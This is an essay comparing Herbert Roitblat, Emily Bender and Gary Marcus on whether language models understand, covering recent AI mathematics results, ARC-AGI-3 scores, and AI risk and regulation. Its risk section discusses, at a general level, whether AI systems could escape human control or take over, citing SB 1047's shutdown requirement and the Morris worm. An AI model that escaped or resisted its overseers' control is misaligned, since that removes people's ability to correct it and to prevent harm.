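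The work he cites doesn't support this. A model that learns gradually may still have learned, as children do, and The Decoder reports that Schaeffer and colleagues warned against concluding that large models cannot have emergent abilities. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI checked for memorised sums by searching the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems. They found only 17. GPT-3 got about 80% of the problems right, and its mistakes often included failing to carry a 1, the kind of mistake Roitblat's schoolchild would make.

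### The human share

Roitblat's February 2025 paper is mostly about how much work people do before a model starts. He calls the share of a model's success that comes from this work anthropogenic debt. He lists 17 things that people contribute, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the training task and the prompt. The only contribution he lists for the machine is adjusting the parameters by gradient descent, which means repeatedly changing them in whatever direction reduces the error. He compares giving the model credit to praising a marathon runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across.

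One of Roitblat's examples is Bongard problems, visual puzzles that each show two groups of six drawings. The solver has to say what the first group has in common that the second lacks. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network to do passably well on a simplified version. The network trained on a million images built from 24 basic kinds of drawing, and then only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with the first group. Kharagorgiev had already done the hardest part, working out what kinds of feature might matter.

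The human contribution to a model's success can also be easy to miss. Goh and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model working alone was better at diagnosis than doctors, including doctors who could use the same model. Roitblat points out that the researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. The study therefore partly compared the researchers' prompt with the doctors' prompts.

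This is worth looking for, but counting entries on a list is a poor way to measure it. The single entry on the machine's side covers billions of parameters, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. People also depend on this kind of help. Nobody designs their own brain, and Einstein learned algebra from other people. Which parts of a problem a system can handle once it has had that help matters more than the number of entries.

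### A checkerboard without two corners

Roitblat thinks models can't handle insight. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, a 2021 article adapted from his book, he contrasts insight problems with path problems. In a path problem, such as winning at chess, the solver has a starting point, a goal and a set of moves, and can usually tell whether a move helps. An insight problem requires a new way of looking at the situation, and until the solver finds one, there may be no sign of progress.

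In one of his examples, a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, and the problem is to work out how many socks someone must take out to be sure of a matching pair. Three are enough, because there are only two colours. Many educated people start working with the ratio, even though it doesn't matter.

Roitblat's 2025 paper uses the mutilated checkerboard problem. A normal board has 32 black and 32 red squares, and 32 dominoes can cover it, each covering two neighbouring squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares after two diagonally opposite corners, both red, are cut off.

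Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long, since even the full board has more than 12 million. But neighbouring squares always have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one red one. The 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour. The board now has 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so the dominoes cannot cover it. The same argument works for a larger board, while someone using trial and error would have to start again.

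Roitblat cites the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who compared insight problems to looking for a diamond in a dark room, where one can feel around on the floor or look for the light switch. He says a model can do either, but can't change from one to the other unless its designers build in both. A model can repeat the checkerboard solution because people have published it. But he wrote that current models would not be able to "solve insight problems for which there is no known answer".

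By then, *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) had provided a little evidence on insight. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and another model two analytic problems and five insight problems. Both models failed the analytic problems every time and did better on the insight problems. Roitblat's argument might lead one to expect the reverse, but the models got partial credit for reaching an answer the long way. They may also have seen the puzzles before, so a fair test of his statement needs a problem that nobody has solved.

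### Problems that nobody had solved

Language models have now solved many such problems. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm runs in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers checked, simplified and clarified the result.

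In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology. The conjecture says that every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it only continuously. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

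These two successes are part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

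Roitblat's statement has turned out to be wrong. Although he was writing about the "current" models of February 2025, his abstract extends the wider argument to "foreseeable" models, and his reasons for doubting them, that they adjust parameters and paraphrase text, apply just as much to the models of 2026. His late-2024 remark that these systems fail to say anything "not already known" has also turned out to be wrong.

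Roitblat's own writing makes it hard to argue that these problems didn't need insight. His main example of invention in the 2024 essay is Henri Poincaré, who found a new class of functions after fifteen days without progress. Roitblat notes that Poincaré couldn't have tried every combination of ideas at random, so he must have had some way of choosing the promising ones. By the same reasoning, a model that finds an algorithm after people have failed for decades must also have some way of choosing promising ideas.

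The earlier calculation also gives a different result for problems like these. Suppose a reasoning system had a 10% chance of solving one and a mimic had a 0.1% chance. If we again start with a 10% chance that the system reasons, a success would raise that to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0009), or about 92%. Each success should count for less if a company tries many problems and announces only the ones its system solves.

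### Training on right answers

Roitblat's "one task" argument also depends on how developers train the models. It assumes that the right response is one "similar to a pattern learned during training". That describes a model that has only learned to predict text. The further training on problems with checkable answers, a form of reinforcement learning, tries instead to increase the average reward,

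E[r(x, y)]

where x is a problem, y is an answer that the model itself has written, and r is the reward, perhaps 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model tries the same problem many times. If three attempts out of fifty work, training makes the steps in those three more probable. It makes no difference to the reward whether anybody has ever written such an answer before.

The model still produces its answer one token at a time, much as a person types a proof, but the training rewards correct answers rather than the production of tokens. Reinforcement learning also favors abilities that Roitblat thought designers would have to build in, since a model that drops a failing approach and looks for another will get more answers right than one that keeps trying the same approach.

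Roitblat's 2025 list of human contributions includes human feedback for reinforcement learning, but has no separate entry for rewards that come from checking answers. Models trained with such rewards still depend on people to choose the practice problems and write the programs that check the answers. This training can also only build on successes that the model sometimes reaches.

### What people still supply

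People also chose the famous problems. Mathematicians had posed the smooth Poincaré conjecture, defined its terms and decided that it mattered long before any model worked on it. The disproof therefore doesn't show that a model can meet Roitblat's requirement that a general intelligence find and frame its own problems, and neither does the work on the minimum spanning tree.

It also helps that a proof is either valid or not. Roitblat follows Herbert Simon in calling a problem well-structured if it has a definite test for a solution, a clear starting point and a known set of moves. Proving a theorem in Lean comes close to this. But he can't dismiss success at mathematics for that reason, because he used the checkerboard problem to show what models lacked, and its answer can also be checked by anyone. In *Puzzles reveal the limits of AI*, the computer scientist Cristopher Moore argues that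 AI can reach an answer by brute force but only people experience the leap from confusion to clarity. Roitblat can't easily use this argument, because he doesn't think understanding requires consciousness.

The ARC-AGI tests give some idea of how much human help still matters. In the original version, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Roitblat imagined how a machine could beat it without reasoning. A program would generate every suitable grid, people would label the possible rules, and the model would report their labels. Generating every grid is impossible, because even a 5-by-5 grid in ten colours has 10²⁵ possible patterns, and the test's grids go up to 30 by 30. But training on a large sample of similar puzzles is much more realistic,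 and would raise the same doubt about whether the machine or people had done the reasoning.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that people could solve every game and that the best models scored under 1%. By November the scores looked like this:

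| Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 79% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) gives the figures for Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and the one for Claude in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The adapted setup raised Astra's score by nearly 30 points, a good example of anthropogenic debt. Yet Astra scored 70% without it on games in which the player has to discover the goal, which is one of the things Roitblat says people do for the machine.

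The games in ARC-AGI-3 still have goals for the player to discover and a program that keeps score. Roitblat's harder cases, such as whether Venice should raise its buildings or rely on flood barriers at the entrance to its lagoon, have neither. People disagree about what would count as a solution, and the results of either choice may take decades to appear. We can't learn much about how well a model would handle such a problem from a proof in topology or a score on ARC-AGI-3.

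## How does he differ from Emily Bender and Gary Marcus on understanding, hype and risk?

Roitblat thinks that people who see intelligence in language models are mostly fooling themselves. In his late-2024 article *State of thought on GenAI*, he calls the idea a "mass hallucination". He suspects that a few people are deceiving others on purpose, but he mostly blames ignorance and "intellectual laziness". He says many of those making the claims build software for a living and know little about a century of research on human intelligence.

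Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, dislike the hype about language models as much as Roitblat does. But the three disagree about what the models lack, and even more about the danger they pose.

### Radiologists, judges and Einstein

Roitblat's main example of a failed prediction comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. By Roitblat's account, Hinton said in 2016 that AI would take over radiology within five years and that there was no point in training more radiologists. Instead, there is a severe shortage of radiologists.

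Hinton told a Toronto conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

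The advice was bad. American hospitals were still struggling to hire radiologists in 2025, and many used AI to help the ones they had. But we can't infer much from the shortage about how well software reads scans, because radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and if scans become cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them. Hinton was also talking about image recognition, years before ChatGPT, so his mistake is poor evidence about language models.

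Another of Roitblat's examples doesn't really fit. He says US Chief Justice John Roberts wondered in his 2023 year-end report whether AI would make judges obsolete. Roberts did raise the question, but he predicted that human judges would "be around for a while".

Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, is an easier target. Roitblat reports him as claiming that GPT-4 matched Einstein's IQ, and that a machine with ten times that IQ could be months away. The second claim makes no sense, because an IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, not an amount of intelligence. On most modern tests,

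IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. People often guess that Einstein's IQ was 160, though there is no record of him taking a test. That would put him four standard deviations above average. Ten times as much would be 1,600, or 100 standard deviations, and no test on human beings could be calibrated that far out.

Roitblat's own reply uses the photoelectric effect, in which dim light of a high frequency can knock electrons out of a metal but bright light of a low frequency can't. Einstein explained this by proposing that light comes in particles whose energy depends on its frequency. Roitblat says a model trained on the physics papers of the time could have described the puzzle, but could not have contradicted those papers with a new theory. This was a fair challenge to anyone comparing GPT-4 to Einstein. It is harder to be as sure about later models,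 because they have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### California's safety bill

Roitblat and Marcus disagreed about SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and build in a way to shut a model down completely. Marcus wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. Roitblat thought it was "a bad law" and that the veto was right.

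Roitblat says worries such as lost jobs, disrupted elections and machines that overpower people are "only sensible if the available AI models are generally intelligent". In his February 2025 paper, he adds that models so dependent on people "cannot escape control", and that rules based on a misunderstanding will be useless or harmful.

But SB 1047 wasn't based on the assumption that the models were intelligent. The harms it covered included a person using a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. In both cases a person can supply the purpose and much of the planning. Someone can also flood an election campaign with fake articles whether or not the program that wrote them understands politics.

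Roitblat partly accepts this. In the 2025 paper he says the foreseeable danger comes from "stupidity", from how people may misuse AI, and from their credulity about what computers can do. Lawyers, his former customers, provide an example. In 2023 a New York judge fined two of them after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The harm didn't require superintelligence, and the lawyers could have avoided it by looking up the cases.

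### Can something stupid get out of control?

A program that understands nothing can escape its maker's control, and one already has. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of machines before anyone could stop it. Morris had written the program himself, but he couldn't control it once it was running. So Roitblat is wrong to infer that people can't lose control of a system if they did most of the work of making it.

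The Morris worm supports Roitblat's view that stupid machines are dangerous. But he goes further and says the danger comes from what computers *cannot* do. Machines can also do harm by being good at something. Roitblat says that if all anyone needs is a system for a specific task, it "probably does not matter" how the system does it. That must also be true when the task is breaking into a bank, so a program that finds real security flaws is dangerous whether or not it has concepts.

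His argument is stronger against stories in which an AI takes over the world. Such a system would have to make long plans, cope with surprises and get around obstacles on its own, which is a large part of what he means by general intelligence. If models can't do these things, he has good reason not to worry about a takeover, but what they can do has changed a great deal since February 2025.

### Bender's octopus

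Bender's best-known argument about meaning comes from a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, another computational linguist. Elizabeth Weil, who profiled Bender for New York magazine, calls it "the octopus paper". Bender and Koller distinguish between form and meaning. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning connects the form to something outside language, above all to what the speaker is trying to communicate. They write this as a set of pairs,

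M ⊆ E × I

where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. To understand someone is to work out the right intent from the expression. A model trained only on text sees expressions and never intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn which go together.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply convincingly that it's a good idea. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't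 know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender still uses the paper in talks. In slides for a medical audience, she adds that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone, because they need interaction.

Bender and Koller's view is close to Roitblat's picture of a speaker who has an idea and a listener who has to guess it. But they think they can show in advance that training on form will not produce understanding. Roitblat treats understanding as a question to test by experiment, though he is confident about how the tests would turn out.

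Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". It couldn't, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. But GPT-3, which came out the same year as their paper and had trained only on predicting text, could usually add even three-digit numbers. The octopus story may still be correct about meaning, but it is evidently hard to tell by argument alone which tasks require meaning.

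### Parrots and sales talk

In 2021 Bender wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who used the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about harm. Large models use a lot of energy and money. Their training text over-represents the people who post most online, along with their prejudices, and there is too much of it for anyone to document. Readers mistake the output for something a person meant. Bender and her colleagues wanted developers to weigh these problems first and to choose and document their data carefully, rather than take whatever was on the web.

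Four years later Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book on how to resist the industry's claims. They treat predictions of AI doom as another kind of hype, because such predictions also make the products sound powerful. The notes to their 2025 WFMU radio interview, *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"*, link to a study of 25,000 workers in which AI saved users an average of 3% of their time.

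In a January 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender objects to the name of the field. She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and supposedly identify criminals from their faces. She says that putting them all under one name suggests that a single technology can do everything.

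Bender and Roitblat both quote the same sentence from the proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. In it, John McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". Roitblat uses the sentence to explain the field's goal, complains that current models are nowhere near it, and wants AI researchers to do better. Bender thinks McCarthy's group used the word "conjecture" to avoid defending the claim or defining its terms, and she thinks researchers should stop calling their work AI.

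In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and avoiding cognitive metaphors. Even Roitblat's word "stupidity" would go against this advice. In August, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter on how to move from the "uncomfortable middle ground" to firm resistance to AI.

### Did a parrot prove the Riemann hypothesis?

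The "stochastic parrot" label has become much harder to defend. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson added a note explaining that the title is a joke, because some readers thought he was insulting the models.

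Three years earlier, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) made a more careful version of the objection in *Large Language Models*. They argued that a simple training task can produce a complicated system. Models learn to group words into phrases and to represent relations between concepts, though nobody trains them to do either. The text also contains a lot of information about the world, because people use language to explain things, describe objects and persuade one another. A model can recover some of this information while it learns to predict words. On this view, the octopus has much more information to learn from than Bender and Koller allowed, since people who write about bears also write about what to do when one attacks.

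Bender and Koller had anticipated part of this in 2020. They accepted that a network's internal representations capture which words have similar meanings, but they thought this was only a weak reflection of meaning and not enough to build a catapult. They also said that a model trained on computer programs, along with tests showing what each program should output, might learn what the programs mean, but only because the tests gave it more than form.

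The second reply protects Bender and Koller's argument but makes it less relevant to today's models. Developers now reward models for writing programs that pass tests and proofs that a checker accepts. By Bender and Koller's own standard, this training includes something besides form. So even if their argument is sound, it no longer shows that current models can't learn any meaning.

Many of Bender's other objections don't depend on whether language models understand. A data centre uses just as much electricity either way. In an interview with Gulan (2026), she asked regulators to protect privacy, the environment and workers' right to organise, and to support ways of checking that a photo or text is authentic.

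### Marcus's odd numbers

Marcus shares much of Bender's view of what models learn. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, he wrote in May 2022 that GPT-3 was "a model of how words relate to one another", not of how language relates to the world. He added that if a parrot could finish the sentence "The sky is", that wouldn't mean it knew anything about the sky.

His explanation of what goes wrong is more technical. In an interview from about the end of 2024, Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, quotes him as saying that language models approximate the function of how people use language, and do it extremely well. But "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". He illustrates this with an experiment from 1998, in which he trained small neural networks to copy a number:

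f(x) = x

He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1 (6 is 110 and 7 is 111), so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the number.

Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a larger scale. They do well close to their training data and become unreliable further away. He says they lack world models, meaning lasting representations of people, objects and events that the system updates as things happen. A system with a world model could watch a new film and explain why a character did something, a test he proposed in 2014.

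Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis applied this in their October 2023 reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. They pointed out that the supposedly general models couldn't reliably count or follow the rules of chess, and that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at five-digit multiplication. They also noted that technology often proves useful for things it wasn't made for. Graphics chips built for video games came to be used to train neural networks, and nobody calls the chips intelligent. This point about technology is a better reply than Roitblat's claim that all the tasks are one task, because it accepts that the models can do many things. The examples of failure, though, were about the models of 2023.

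Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. He compares the networks to quick intuition and the symbols to slow, deliberate reasoning. His favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (December 2025) reports his argument that people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems.

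### Was Marcus wrong about the wall?

In 2022 Marcus published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which argued that larger models would not lead to general intelligence. The obvious objection is that the models kept improving, and Casey Newton, a technology journalist, made a version of it in December 2024. Riley (2024) reports in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton described a camp of critics who believe that "AI is fake and it sucks", and blamed Marcus for inspiring them. Newton thought they were so fixed on the technology's current limits that they missed its progress. Riley, himself a sceptic, thought Newton was wrong about nearly everything.

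Marcus gave his best answer after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The ARC Prize organisation reported that Astra played the organisation's puzzle games by writing compact symbolic notes for itself about how each game worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. In his view, progress came from adding the symbolic models he had said were missing.

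Astra's notes support Marcus's view that symbols help a system to reason, but if Astra learned to write the notes through training, they count against his view that people have to program in part of the structure. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works, so we can't yet say which of his claims it supports.

Marcus has been just as careful about mathematics. When OpenAI published a large batch of results in October, Marcus (2026) said in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean that wouldn't work outside mathematics, and that nobody could tell which without the failure rate or a description of the method. In November, Marcus (2026) called the proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that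 Alpöge had guided the work for months. Roitblat's idea of anthropogenic debt leads to much the same point, which is a good one about the Riemann hypothesis but a weak one about the minimum spanning tree algorithm, where the researchers credited AI with the main ideas.

### Who should worry about what

Marcus is much more alarmed than Roitblat. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he says that humans are too widespread and resilient for AI to kill everyone, but that AI companies are taking irreversible risks without a plan or the public's consent. In a PBS News television interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued that the industry can't be left to police itself. A week later, in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reported his warning that AI will cost lives.

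Marcus still thinks some proposals go too far. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban but said that a temporary pause might be necessary and that the country certainly needs an AI agency.

| | Roitblat | Bender | Marcus |
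|---|---|---|---|
| What models lack | Concepts separate from word statistics | A link between form and meaning | World models and reliable abstraction |
| Could machines understand? | Yes, in principle | Not from form alone | Yes, with a different design |
| What to build instead | Systems that find their own ways to represent problems | Tools for specific purposes, with documented data | Neural networks combined with symbols |
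| Harms that matter most | Misuse of, and misplaced trust in, stupid machines | Fake text, bias, energy use, harm to workers | Reckless use of unreliable systems nobody can control |
| What governments should do | Avoid rules that assume intelligence | Protect privacy, workers, the environment and authentic media | Create an AI agency and perhaps pause development |

Roitblat is closer to Marcus than to Bender on how to build a better machine. Roitblat and Marcus both think general intelligence is possible but needs new inventions. Their work is also connected to an old argument about neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. Critics argued that the researchers had done the hard part themselves by choosing how to represent the words. Roitblat models his own criticism on theirs, and Marcus wrote a 1992 monograph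 on how children learn language.

On risk, Roitblat is closer to Bender than to Marcus, because both he and Bender see the fear of superintelligence as a product of hype. But Bender lists many harms that a mindless system can cause and asks governments to deal with them. Roitblat mentions stupidity and credulity but mostly explains why people needn't fear intelligence.

Roitblat differs from both in how he would settle the question of understanding. Bender and Koller rely mainly on an argument about what text contains, and Marcus on tasks that models fail. Roitblat wants evidence about the concepts behind the answers, so a model could pass every one of Marcus's tests and still not understand, which makes Roitblat's position harder to refute. Marcus wrote in 2022 that if models like GPT-3 could work out how language relates to the world, it would be enormous evidence that a mind can start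 as a blank slate. At the end of 2024 he also made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten tasks for AI, and in September 2026 he said that, as far as he knew, no system had yet done any of them.
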